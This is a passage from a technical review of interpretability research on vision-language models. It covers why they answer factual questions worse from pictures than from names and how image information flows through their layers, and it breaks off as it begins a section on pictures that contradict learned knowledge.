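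Transfer from text to images is also unreliable. In models that can generate both, *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) found that only a small fraction of successful text edits showed up in the images. Some of that loss comes from the difficulty of drawing a fact clearly, rather than from where the model stores it.

Basu and colleagues scored MultEdit only on questions with pictures. They did not test the edited LLaVA on text questions that name the same subjects, so their results can't show whether an edit made through "this building" also changes the answer to "Which city is the Space Needle in?" If the text answer stayed the same, the edit would have changed how the model responds to the picture and the phrase but left the fact it had learned from text in place.

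## Recognising the subject first and recalling the fact second

VLMs usually answer factual questions about a building much less well from a picture than from its name, even when they recognise the building. This gap suggests that they can't look up facts about a pictured building in layers 1 to 4. The leading explanation is that a model can't start recalling facts until it has recognised the subject. Recognition takes very little processing when the question names the subject, but it may take up half the network when the subject is pictured, which leaves fewer layers for recall.

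### The cost of showing instead of naming

Cohen and colleagues used PopVQA to measure how much accuracy models lose when a picture replaces the subject's name. They included only subjects that the model had already named correctly from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when given the name and 27.6% when given the picture. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell much less, from 47.6% to 43.3%.

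Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 VLMs with text counterparts on 1,000 questions each, again about subjects that the VLM had named. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures than with names. For the four LLaVA models, accuracy fell by 36% to 44% in relative terms. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, fell from 30% to 19%, a 37% drop.

| Model | Type | Study | With name | With picture | Share of score lost |
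|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | Cohen and colleagues | 45.3% | 27.6% | 39% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | Adapter | Cohen and colleagues | 65.6% | 53.4% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL | Adapter | Cohen and colleagues | 47.6% | 43.3% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | Venhoff and colleagues | 30% | 19% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | Venhoff and colleagues | 44% | 28% | 36% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | Venhoff and colleagues | 41% | 23% | 44% |
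| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | Venhoff and colleagues | 68% | 56% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | Venhoff and colleagues | 30% | 28% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | Venhoff and colleagues | 49% | 53% | Gained 8% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | Venhoff and colleagues | 36% | 31% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Native | Venhoff and colleagues | 77% | 73% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | Venhoff and colleagues | 40% | 40% | 0% |

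The two studies used different questions but found similar losses for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 39% and 37%. This agreement is reassuring because Venhoff and colleagues list Llama-2-7B-chat as the model's text counterpart, but its actual backbone is Vicuna, a different fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna may not know exactly the same facts. Cohen and colleagues asked the same VLM both versions of each question, so a difference in knowledge between two models can't explain their gap.

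Some of the 11 losses are too small to mean much. Each score is based on 1,000 questions, so two scores from independent samples can differ by about four points by chance. The margin is narrower here because both models answered the same questions, but four of the 11 models lost four points or fewer.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. Qwen2-VL answered 44.5% of questions about paintings correctly from the picture and 27.6% from the title, perhaps because the picture let it make a better guess. For celebrities, it did 12.5 points worse with the picture. Leaving out the paintings would raise its overall gap from about 4 points to about 7.

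Newer models also do worse when they are shown the subject than when the question names it, though the available figures include subjects the models failed to recognise. In *GraphSeer* (2026), a study of image search, Qwen3.5-27B answered 6% of the questions on one benchmark correctly from the photograph and 8% when the question named the subject. On another benchmark, it answered 11% and 14%. With 500 questions per benchmark, these gaps amount to about 10 and 15 questions. Nikandrou and colleagues found losses of roughly 8 to 28 points on encyclopedic questions about cultural items. GPT-5.2 had the largest loss despite strong overall scores, so general ability evidently doesn't remove the gap.

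### Architecture or amount of training

None of the five native models that Venhoff and colleagues tested lost more than about 5% of its accuracy, while most adapter models lost more. But attaching a picture encoder to a finished language model does not always cause a loss. Qwen2.5-VL is also an adapter model, and its larger version did better with pictures than its text backbone did with names.

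The researchers suggest that Qwen2.5-VL compensates for its design with multimodal training on more than four trillion tokens, whereas LLaVA-1.5 had about 1.2 million image-text examples. The models with small losses were all trained on far more image data than the LLaVA models, whatever their design, so the results can't separate the effect of design from that of the amount of training.

The comparison is also easier for native models, because they don't have to match a separate text backbone.

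Gemma 3 does not always answer as accurately from pictures as from names. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report that Gemma-3-12B scored 80.7% on factual questions with names and 66.5% with pictures. They did not first check that the model recognised each subject, so misrecognition could account for much of the difference. The two question sets also didn't match, with 453 questions using names and 1,265 using pictures. The finding that Gemma 3 loses no accuracy with pictures applies only to subjects it can name.

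### Swapping one subject for another

To find out when a model recognises its subject, which accuracy scores can't show, Cohen and colleagues asked the model to name the subject of one picture, but at a chosen layer they replaced the states of all the visual tokens with those from another picture. Suppose the first picture shows the Space Needle and the second the CN Tower. If the model still answers "Space Needle", the question tokens had already received enough information to identify it before the swap, whereas "CN Tower" means they had not.

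In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer switched abruptly from the inserted subject to the original one when the swap was made at about layer 20 of 32. In LLaVA-MORE, a similar model with a newer backbone, the switch came at about layer 17 with the SigLIP image encoder, and more gradually at about layer 24 with CLIP. When the two subjects were of different kinds, such as a basketball player and a company logo, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the inserted one every time for swaps up to layer 14, even though the question tokens had already had 13 layers in which to receive information from the original image.

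Cohen and colleagues describe two possible explanations for this result. The model may recognise the subject and start recalling facts about it at the same time, with information that arrives in the middle layers overriding what came before. Or it may do almost nothing with the subject until the middle layers and then recall facts in the few remaining layers.

The prompt asked only for the subject's name, so the experiment shows when the model uses the picture to name the subject, but not when it recalls a fact about it. The experiment also gives only an upper limit on when recognition happens, because the visual tokens could contain the subject's identity long before the model uses it at the question tokens.

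### Holding the image states still

To test whether the visual tokens contain the subject's identity earlier, Cohen and colleagues froze them by copying their states at an early layer into every following layer up to about layer 20. This prevented attention and MLP blocks from refining the visual tokens in those layers, while the question tokens could still attend to them. If the model still named the subject, the early states already contained enough information to identify it.

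When the researchers froze the states from layer 0, the projector's output, LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of its subjects with SigLIP and more than 30% with CLIP. LLaVA-1.5-7B depended more on processing inside the text backbone. It named more subjects with each extra layer before the freeze, and caught up with the two LLaVA-MORE models only when the freeze began at layer 13.

Image states seem to change little inside some other adapter models too. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied visual-token states from layers 2–4 of the 18-layer PaliGemma into layers 15–17. The output barely changed, with an average KL divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to the text tokens. This is weaker evidence than the freezing experiment, because the image information may already have passed to the text tokens by layer 15, in which case substituting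 almost any image states would have little effect. The prompts were also about counting objects and captions, so none required the model to recall a fact.

LLaVA-MORE represents many subjects' identities at the start of the network but uses them only after the middle. The delay may come less from recognising the subject than from passing its identity to the tokens that use it.

### Running out of layers

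The simplest explanation for the gap, and the one Cohen and colleagues favour, is that too few layers remain after recognition. They note that when asked to name the spouse, parent or child of the person in a picture, the models often named the pictured person instead. We would expect this mistake from a model that had recognised the subject but had too few layers left to recall the fact.

If late recognition of the subject leaves too few layers for recalling the fact, deeper models should lose less accuracy. LLaVA-1.6-34B lost a smaller share of its accuracy than LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it also had a larger backbone and different training. LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B are easier to compare because they were trained in much the same way. The 7B model has 32 layers and lost 37% of its accuracy, while the 13B model has 40 layers and lost 36%. The eight extra layers seem to have made no difference,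 though recognition may also take more layers in the larger model.

Cohen and colleagues used the freezing experiment to test this more directly. They divided the subjects that each LLaVA-MORE model could name into those it still named when the visual tokens were frozen before layer 5 and those that needed later layers. If the model simply runs out of layers, it should lose less accuracy on the first group.

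Replacing a subject's name with its picture lowered accuracy slightly more for subjects the model recognised early than for those it recognised late. The drop was 18.2 points for the early group and 15.4 for the late group with the CLIP encoder, and 18.3 and 17.0 with SigLIP. Accuracy was higher for the early group whether the question gave a name or a picture. The researchers conclude that models recognise well-known subjects sooner, but that recognising a subject sooner doesn't help them recall facts about it.

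The ratio of the two accuracies is a fairer measure than the gap in points, though, because the model also knew more about the early group. With CLIP, accuracy with pictures was 59% of accuracy with names for the early group and 55% for the late group. With SigLIP, the figures were 56% and 50%. By this measure, early recognition comes with a small advantage, but far from enough to close the gap between pictures and names.

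The test is also limited because "recognised early" means that the early image states were good enough to identify the subject. The question tokens may still have received information from those states only in the middle layers, so early recognition may not have left more layers for recall. The results therefore count against the idea that models lose layers to refining the image states, but models may still lose layers before the question tokens use those states.

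### Bypassing the early layers

Venhoff and colleagues instead propose that the model recognises the subject in the middle layers, too late to use the early MLP blocks that recall facts about a name. On this account, recall depends on which layers remain after recognition, so adding ten layers at the top of the network would help only if they stored the missing facts.

Attribution patching identified the blocks that mattered, with noise added to the name in the text models and to the visual tokens in the VLMs. The text models all showed effects in the early layers at the name and in the middle-to-late layers at the last token of the prompt. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same two effects when given a picture, with the first at the visual tokens instead of the name. The three LLaVA models showed only the effect at the last token.

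This matches the pattern of losses, but the researchers traced only questions that each model had answered correctly. The LLaVA models evidently recalled those facts without detectable help from early blocks at the visual tokens, so those blocks can't be the only source of facts. This fits the finding by Nief and colleagues that text-only models can sometimes retrieve a fact at the end of the prompt.

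To find when the subject's identity appears, Venhoff and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict a picture's class from the average state of the question tokens. They used 2,500 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, each with a factual question that GPT-4.1 wrote about the class. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well throughout.

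The probes read the question tokens, so they show when the picture's subject reaches the question. The freezing experiment suggests that the subject can become recognisable in the visual tokens much earlier, which these probes can't detect. The probes were also trained on only about 500 pictures, or ten per class. Their classes are kinds of things, and a particular building may take longer to recognise than a kind of dog.

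A second argument for the bypass is that the projector's output doesn't resemble words. Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens in the LLaVA models with the word vectors in the backbone's vocabulary and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.08. They take this as a sign that the early layers can't use the picture.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that visual tokens should be compared with the states that words reach inside the network when they appear in sentences, rather than with the vocabulary. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers they studied, this comparison gave a sensible description for 68% of visual tokens, against 24% for the logit lens. In the early layers, visual tokens most resembled the states that words have in about layers 8 to 16.

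A visual token enters layer 1 resembling a word that has already passed through ten layers, but the early MLP blocks learned their responses from words that had not. This may explain how the token could be meaningful and still get little from those blocks. The explanation is an inference, since Krojer and colleagues did not test recall. Their descriptions of visual tokens came from captions of everyday scenes and included words such as "clocks", so they don't show that a visual token identifies a particular tower.

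Models with small gaps still seem to take longer to process a picture than a name. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a statement that contradicted a fact they knew, then asked about the subject by name or by picture. They switched off MLP blocks at the visual tokens, five layers at a time. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off the early blocks weakened the learned answer most, which supports the claim that these models use early blocks to recall facts about pictures. In Ministral-3-8B, the important blocks were in layers 9 to 14.

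But copying later visual-token states into the first layer made all three models process the picture more like a name. So the picture was not yet in its most usable form in the early layers, even in the two models that recalled facts there. A model can start recalling facts while it is still processing the picture, so an account that puts all of recognition before all of recall is too simple.

### Supplying the missing MLP outputs

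The strongest evidence for the bypass comes from an experiment in which Venhoff and colleagues supplied the early-layer outputs that LLaVA models had failed to produce themselves. For each model, they chose 100 questions that the text counterpart answered correctly and the VLM answered wrongly. They ran the text model on each question with the subject's name written in, saved the outputs of its early MLP blocks at the name's tokens, and inserted these outputs into the VLM as it processed the picture.

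The VLM's prompt has no name, so the researchers needed a place to put them. They call their solution heuristic patching. For each possible starting position $p$, they estimated how much the patch would push the VLM towards the text model's answer:

$$s(p) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \left(m^{\text{text}}_{\ell,i} - m^{\text{VLM}}_{\ell,p+i}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial m^{\text{VLM}}_{\ell,p+i}}$$

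Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the name, $m_{\ell}$ is the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is usually the score of the text model's first answer token minus that of the VLM's first answer token. When the two tokens were the same, they instead used a measure based on the text model's ten most likely tokens. They patched all the chosen layers at the position with the highest $s(p)$ and then generated the VLM's answer.

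On average, this corrected 35% of the answers, while writing the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%. Back-patching corrected 13%. It copies the VLM's own visual-token states from later layers into earlier ones and reruns the model from there, so that the earlier layers can process a more developed representation of the image.

The search partly explains the margin over random positions. The text model answered all of these questions correctly, so a position that favours its answer favours the correct answer. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers and reported the best.

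A larger problem is that the patched outputs may already contain the fact. This objection follows from the design, and no experiment has confirmed it for these models. If the text model enriches names as Geva and colleagues found, its outputs at "Perito Moreno Glacier" may already encode the link to Argentina. Patching them into the VLM would then supply the answer, or something close to it, and the 35% would show only that a VLM can use a fact the text model has already retrieved. The 16% at random positions is consistent with this, since the fact might help at any position.

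A useful control would be to patch the text model's outputs for a different landmark in Argentina into the VLM. If the VLM still answered correctly, the patch would be supplying the country. Patching in the glacier's name before the early MLP blocks have processed it would test the bypass more directly, because the VLM's own blocks would then have to retrieve the fact.

Back-patching comes closer to that test because it adds nothing from another model, and its weak result is some evidence against the bypass explanation. But the version used here did not test that explanation fairly in every model. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the researchers copied states from layers 27–37 into layers 13–23. The early MLP blocks, which the image bypasses under this explanation, come before layer 13, so they never processed the improved states.

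### The same difficulty in text

Text-only models have a similar problem with questions that require two facts in a row. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer as John Lennon before it can recall Yoko Ono. The prompt refers to Lennon without naming him, just as a photograph can show the Space Needle without naming it.

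The model's states were read by inserting them into another prompt that makes the model describe what they represent. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the entity in Lennon's role in each question first became readable at about layer 8, at the end of the first part of the prompt. The final answer appeared at the last token at about layer 17. The two-step account predicts the same order for pictures, although the first step finishes much sooner when the model starts from words.

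If late recognition causes the failures, the intermediate person should appear in later layers when the model gets the final answer wrong. This happened in four of the six models, most clearly in LLaMA 3 8B, where the person appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and layer 11.9 when it was wrong. In the other two models, the person appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

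Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching to test the idea, and it could repair between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. They counted a failure as repaired if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of such pairs. Achieving these repair rates in practice would require knowing in advance which pair to use.

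A model doesn't always work through its facts in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps and found that the final answer could become readable before the intermediate ones. They propose that the lower MLP layers recall many related facts at once and that attention later selects among them. The answers did not appear out of order in two-step questions. Since a question about a picture has two steps, the finding doesn't contradict the two-step account, but that account may not hold for longer questions, such as one about the mayor of the city where a pictured building stands.

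### Different components for pictures and names

The bypass explanation implies that a model with no gap uses the same mechanism for pictures and names. Nikankin and colleagues examined this in more detail than a layer-by-layer trace allows, by looking for circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They searched separately for the circuits behind the text and picture versions of five tasks, including factual recall. A circuit here is a small set of attention heads and individual MLP neurons that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task.

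The two circuits shared about 18% of their components on average, after correction for chance. The overlap was about 38% at the last token of the prompt and 12% at the question's words, even though those words were the same in both versions. The circuits shared almost no components at the data positions, which held the name or the visual tokens.

The researchers then exchanged parts of the circuits. Replacing the question part or the last-token part of the picture circuit with its text equivalent reduced performance only slightly, so different components were doing similar work in those parts. But exchanging the parts that processed the name and the picture reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components. Once the model has extracted what it needs from the picture, it therefore seems to handle the rest of the question much as it would with a name.

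This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Venhoff and colleagues that Gemma-3-12B uses the same recall mechanism for pictures as for names. Both results can be right because the studies worked at different levels of detail. Both kinds of question may depend on the same early-layer MLP blocks but on different neurons inside them. In that case, Gemma does not use the same mechanism for both.

Nikankin and colleagues also tried back-patching, choosing the best layers for each model and task. It closed about 32% of the gap between text and pictures across all five tasks. On factual recall, it added only 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 2.4 in Pixtral-12B and 1.8 in Gemma-3-12B. Pixtral's gain closed about 6% of its 38.4-point gap. In over half of the settings for Qwen2-VL and Gemma, back-patching helped more when applied to the text questions than to the pictures, so even the small gains may have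 come from the extra processing alone.

The model may need more processing at the question's words to recall facts. This is consistent with evidence from LLaVA-MORE that a subject can be identifiable in the visual tokens and still reach the question's words late. If the delay is in that transfer, improving the visual tokens won't help much.

### Why one model has both early and late results

Studies of LLaVA have found evidence that layers 1 to 4 matter for recalling facts, and evidence that the model doesn't finish recognising the subject until layer 20. The studies differ in what they changed between runs and where they measured the effect.

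| Study of a LLaVA model | What the researchers changed | Where they looked | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | The words that refer to the picture | MLP outputs at those words | 1–4 |
| Ko and colleagues | The face in the picture | MLP outputs at the visual tokens | 7–12 |
| Bhutani and colleagues | The quality of the photograph | All visual-token states | Restoring them mostly fails after about 10 |
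| Cohen and colleagues | The subject of the picture | All visual-token states | Swapping them fails after about 20 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Noise on the visual tokens | All MLP and attention blocks | Middle to late, at the last token |

Basu and colleagues changed only the words, and the other researchers in the table changed only the picture, so neither kind of result rules out the other.

The choice of corruption can affect the result even when researchers study the same tokens. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), restoring the text tokens at every layer brought back the correct answer when the model's input picture was random noise, so those tokens had absorbed enough information from the original picture to produce it. When the researchers instead paired two meaningful pictures, the text tokens did not override the picture still present in the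 model's input. The text tokens carried the same kind of information in both tests, but it determined the answer only when the visual tokens held no useful information.

The swap and the repair of degraded photographs are similar interventions, yet one stops working about ten layers after the other. In a swap, the inserted picture is complete and can overwrite what the question tokens took from the first one, whereas a degraded picture may leave them with a wrong answer that is harder to replace. The tasks also differ, since naming a particular person or logo probably requires finer detail than answering many questions about photographs. Running both tests on the same questions would show how much each difference matters.

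Inconsistent use of "early" and "middle" adds to the confusion. Meng and colleagues described the site at layer 15 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL as part of the middle layers, but Venhoff and colleagues cite the same work as evidence for recall in early layers. The same relative depth in a 32-layer LLaVA model is about layer 10, which is well above the layers 1 to 4 that Basu and colleagues call early and within the range that Ko and colleagues found for faces.

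Differences in method and vocabulary explain most of the contradiction, but one disagreement remains. If the early effects that Basu and colleagues found come from retrieving stored facts, the subject's identity must reach the words "this building" by about layer 4. But Venhoff and colleagues' probes could barely identify the subject from LLaVA's question tokens at that depth. The probe results are not conclusive, because averaging over the whole question might have hidden a signal at one word, and the probes used ImageNet classes rather than landmarks. They still make it more likely that the early effects came from restoring the reference to the picture, and that the model recalled the fact about the building later.

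## How information from the image reaches the answer

When a question refers to the Space Needle in an image as "this building", those words can help the model recall a fact about it only if attention first brings them information from the visual tokens. Basu and colleagues call this movement information transfer. They study which token positions pass information to the last token, and in which layers, separately from which weights store the fact.

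### Measuring what attention moves

To follow the transfer, Basu and colleagues calculated attention contributions. In each layer, an attention head gives every pair of positions a weight, which is the share of its attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. The head also turns the state of token $j$ into a vector to pass on. The contribution of $j$ to $i$ is the weight times this vector, added up over all $H$ heads:

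$$a_{ij}^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} A_{ij}^{(l,k)} \left(h_j^{(l-1)} W_V^{(l,k)}\right) W_O^{(l,k)}$$

Here $A_{ij}^{(l,k)}$ is the weight in head $k$ of layer $l$, and $h_j^{(l-1)}$ is the state of token $j$ after the previous layer. The matrix $W_V$ selects what the head passes on, and $W_O$ converts it back into the form of a state. Adding the contributions from every $j$ gives everything the attention block adds to token $i$.

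Attention weights alone can mislead. Suppose one token gets a weight of 0.30 and passes on a vector of length 1, while another gets a weight of 0.05 and passes on a vector of length 10. The second contributes more (0.50 against 0.30). Even a large contribution shows only what attention added to a state, and later layers may not use it.

Basu and colleagues measured contributions from the visual tokens to the last token of the visual constraint, such as "building", and from there to the last token of the question. In LLaVA, the visual tokens contributed most to the constraint's last token in the first attention layer, and nearly all of that came from about the last 36 of the 576 visual tokens. The constraint's last token contributed most to the question's last token much later, in layers 16 and 17. Basu and colleagues didn't measure contributions that go directly from the visual tokens to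 the question's last token, so their results can't show that the path through the constraint is the main one.

### The last 36 visual tokens

Basu and colleagues suggest that the last 36 visual tokens may summarise the parts of the image that matter for the question. The summary can't depend on the question, because the visual tokens come before the question. Since these tokens' contribution peaks in the first layer, the image encoder would have to produce the summary before the text backbone begins. The tokens follow the image grid row by row, so the last 36 cover the bottom row and the right half of the row above, which in a photograph of the Space Needle would probably show the street.

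A simpler explanation is that these tokens come near the end of the sequence. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2024) found that text tokens attend more to visual tokens in that position, and attributed this to rotary position embedding, the scheme by which the backbone represents distances between tokens. The bias weakened after about the tenth layer. *ASAP* (2026) gives the same explanation and calls the bias an artefact unrelated to meaning. Both papers measured attention weights, which are only one part of a contribution, so applying their explanation to the last 36 tokens is an inference. Reversing the order of the visual tokens after the encoder would test it. If the large contributions still came from the end of the sequence, position would be responsible.

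Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether LLaVA-1.5 summarizes the image in the last row of visual tokens. They blocked that row from attending to all other visual tokens, and the model named objects as well as before, even when the block covered every layer. This is evidence against the text backbone building such a summary, but the block would not remove a summary already written by the image encoder.

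Their other experiment shows more directly where information about an object is located. They took photographs containing a small object, replaced the visual tokens at and immediately around it with an average visual token, and asked for a description. Replacing these tokens, 33 on average, removed about 72% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 had mentioned before. Replacing 40 random tokens removed only 2%. Replacing the three or so "register" tokens per image, unusually large vectors that earlier researchers thought might hold information about the whole picture, removed 5%. So although an encoder mixes information between patches, most of what LLaVA needs to name a small object stays close to that object.

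### Two routes, two opposite conclusions

Information from the image can reach the last token in two main ways. On the direct route, the last token attends to the visual tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question tokens first take in information from the visual tokens, and the last token then gets it from the question tokens. Basu and colleagues measured a text-mediated path.

Two groups of researchers traced how image information reaches the answer in LLaVA models and came to opposite conclusions. Both used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions. Neo and colleagues used 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and stopped the last token from attending to the object's visual tokens and their neighbours, about ten layers at a time. Blocking layers 5 to 14 made almost no difference. Blocking layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of its original level,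 and blocking all layers reduced it to 67%. They concluded that the last token extracts information about the object directly, in the middle to late layers.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues concluded in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that information from the image reaches the answer mainly through the question tokens. They used six types of question about everyday scenes, with about 920 examples of each, and blocked attention between chosen tokens in nine layers at a time, mainly in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B. Stopping the last token from attending to the image barely changed the probability of the answer for most question types. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image cut the probability by about 60% on average when the block covered roughly the first five layers. A second drop of about 21% occurred around layer 10 in four of the six question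 types.

The early drop came mainly from parts of the picture away from the objects in the question, and the later drop from the objects themselves. In the middle layers, this information then moved from the question tokens to the last token. This sequence may explain the long gap Basu and colleagues found between layer 1 and layers 16 and 17, which they thought counter-intuitive. The word "building" may still be receiving details about the tower around layer 10, so it would be of little use to the last token before then.

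The disagreement comes more from what each group blocked and asked than from the model. Neo and colleagues did not block attention from the question tokens to the image, so they could not measure the text-mediated route. The model kept two-thirds of its performance without direct access to the object, which suggests that another route was available.

Zhang and colleagues tested both routes, but three of their six question types named the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" In two of these three types, the last token got most of the information it needed from the answer options. This makes sense because the model only had to pick a word already in the question. Neo and colleagues' questions named no options, so the model had to produce the word itself.

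### Swapping pictures to find the usual route

A knockout measures how well a model performs without a connection. To find out which route a model normally uses, Salazar, Frank and colleagues, in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), used activation patching with pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair had the same question but different answers, and the model had to answer both correctly. They ran the model on the first picture but replaced the question tokens' states in every layer with those from the run on the second. The visual tokens then corresponded to the first picture's answer and the question tokens to the second's, so the model's response showed which tokens it relied on.

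They tried this on three tasks: recognition (identifying an object), spatial relations (saying where one object was relative to another), and localisation (saying where an object was in the picture). Each task had a synthetic version, with coloured shapes on a white background, and a version with mostly natural photographs. For spatial relations and localisation in the photographs, they made the second picture by flipping the first left to right.

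Qwen3-VL-4B, the main model, followed the visual tokens in 100% of synthetic recognition pairs and 97% of natural ones, though there were only 61 natural pairs. For spatial relations, it followed the question tokens in 98% of synthetic pairs and 91% of natural ones. For localisation, it always followed the visual tokens when the images showed shapes on a white background, but it followed the question tokens in 90% of cases with photographs.

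The researchers suggest that a cluttered photograph forces the model to pick out the object before working out its position. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found signs that models first identify an object and then locate it.

Swapping states one layer at a time gave consistent results. In the recognition task, replacing the question tokens had no effect at any layer, while replacing the visual tokens remained effective through most of the network. In the spatial task, the useful information appeared first in the visual tokens, then in the question tokens at intermediate layers, and finally in the last token. The larger Qwen3-VL models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, used the same routes, although on synthetic relations the 8-billion model followed the question tokens in only 79.5% of pairs. InternVL3.5 behaved similarly, but LLaVA-1.5 used the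 text-mediated route for localisation in both kinds of image.

In these experiments, some of the information that seems to pass directly from the image to the last token may instead pass through the chat-formatting tokens, which mark the turns of a conversation. The researchers did not include these tokens in the group they swapped. Any that sit between the question and the last token can attend to the image, so they would have kept information about the first image.

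The route also depends on whether the prompt lists the possible answers. In the main experiments, the prompt asked for a one-word answer without naming any candidates. When the researchers listed the candidates, the question tokens began to carry the object's identity in the recognition task, and replacing those tokens in the middle layers could change the model's answer. Accuracy was about the same with and without the list, so the change of route doesn't reflect a change in difficulty. Paraphrasing the question without adding options left the route unchanged.

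This result helps reconcile the two knockout studies, because the group that found the text-mediated route used multiple-choice questions. It also affects studies of factual recall that use such questions, like the one by Ashok and colleagues, because the model may use a different route for multiple-choice questions than for open ones, such as which city a building is in.

### When one route replaces another

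Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, and its object recognition accuracy did not fall. The text-mediated route was evidently able to take over.

Their test with a random-noise picture supports this. Given only the question-token states, the model still recognised the object in 82% of natural cases and 100% of synthetic ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

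| Task | Pictures | Followed the visual tokens in swapped pairs | Accuracy change: last token can't attend to image | Accuracy change: question tokens can't attend to image | Accuracy from question tokens with a noise image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 100% | 0 points | 0 points | 100% |
| Recognition | Natural | 97% | +1.4 | −2.7 | 82% |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 2% | 0 | −10.5 | 100% |
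| Spatial relations | Natural | 9% | −1.5 | −34.9 | 95% |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Localisation | Natural | 10% | +3.6 | −18.3 | 96% |

The 100% for synthetic localisation in the last column comes from taking the likeliest of the four permitted directions as the model's answer. When its answers were unrestricted, the model almost always answered "center", which was not one of the four.

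In text-only models, researchers have found backup components that partly make up for the loss of others. The replacement here is more complete, so a knockout shows what a model can do without a connection, which may differ from what it normally does with it. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that models could describe a picture when the words they were generating could attend only to the question tokens, not to the image. *CAR* (2026), a study of discarding visual tokens to save computation, cites this result and that of Zhang and colleagues as evidence that models normally use the text-mediated route. Both results come from knockouts, so they show that models can use this route but not that they usually do.

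The same problem affects traces that add noise to the image, such as those of Venhoff and colleagues. Once the noise has destroyed the information in the visual tokens, restoring a state elsewhere may bring back the answer even if the model would have relied on the visual tokens in an ordinary run.

Swapping pictures can also miss part of how a model uses the image, as the results for LLaVA-1.5 illustrate. Replacing the question tokens suggested that this model, too, recognised shapes by the direct route. Yet when the question tokens could not attend to the image, its accuracy on the shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no picture. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by only half a point. One possible explanation is that the question tokens pass the shape's location to the last token. The two pictures in each synthetic recognition pair differ in shape but not in position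 or colour, so this information would be the same in both runs, and swapping it would change nothing. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it suggests that the two routes can work together as well as replace each other.

### From visible objects to stored facts

Salazar and colleagues used three tasks, none of which requires a learned fact about a particular entity. A model can answer that a shape is a star, or that a cup is to the left of a plate, from the image and the meanings of ordinary words. Any conclusion from these tasks about how a model gets from a photograph of the Space Needle to "Seattle" is therefore an inference.

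The results could support either route. Identifying the tower resembles recognition, which would suggest that the last token gets the tower's identity directly and that recall has to happen there, in the remaining layers. But the model must also combine the tower with a request for its city, and the researchers found that the text-mediated route dominates when a task requires combining information. If that holds here, the tower's identity could reach the word "building" first, and the model could retrieve facts about the tower there before passing anything on.

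Existing experiments on knowledge questions don't settle which route the information takes. Zhang and colleagues repeated their knockouts on OK-VQA and a related dataset, A-OKVQA, whose questions call for outside knowledge, and again found the text-mediated pattern. But their method can't distinguish the route a model usually uses from one it uses only when the usual route is blocked, and many OK-VQA questions concern kinds of things rather than individual entities. Cohen and colleagues did use named people, places and logos, but they replaced all the visual tokens at once. This changes what both the question tokens and the last token receive, so it can't show which route the information took.

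A more direct test would pair images of the Space Needle and the CN Tower and replace only the question-token states, without listing any cities in the prompt. If the answer changed from "Seattle" to "Toronto", the model would be getting either the tower's identity or the city itself from the question tokens. Ko and colleagues came close to this design by swapping faces, but they found the largest effect at the visual tokens, where both routes begin.

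## When the picture contradicts what the model has learned

Researchers can test whether a model follows a picture or what it has learned when the two conflict by showing it a picture of a blue strawberry and asking two questions. The right answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is "blue", because the question is about the picture, while the right answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is "red", because the question is about strawberries in general.

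The answer "blue" follows the image, and "red" follows learned knowledge. Each is right for only one of the two questions, so a model that always relied on the same source would get half of them wrong.

### Which source wins

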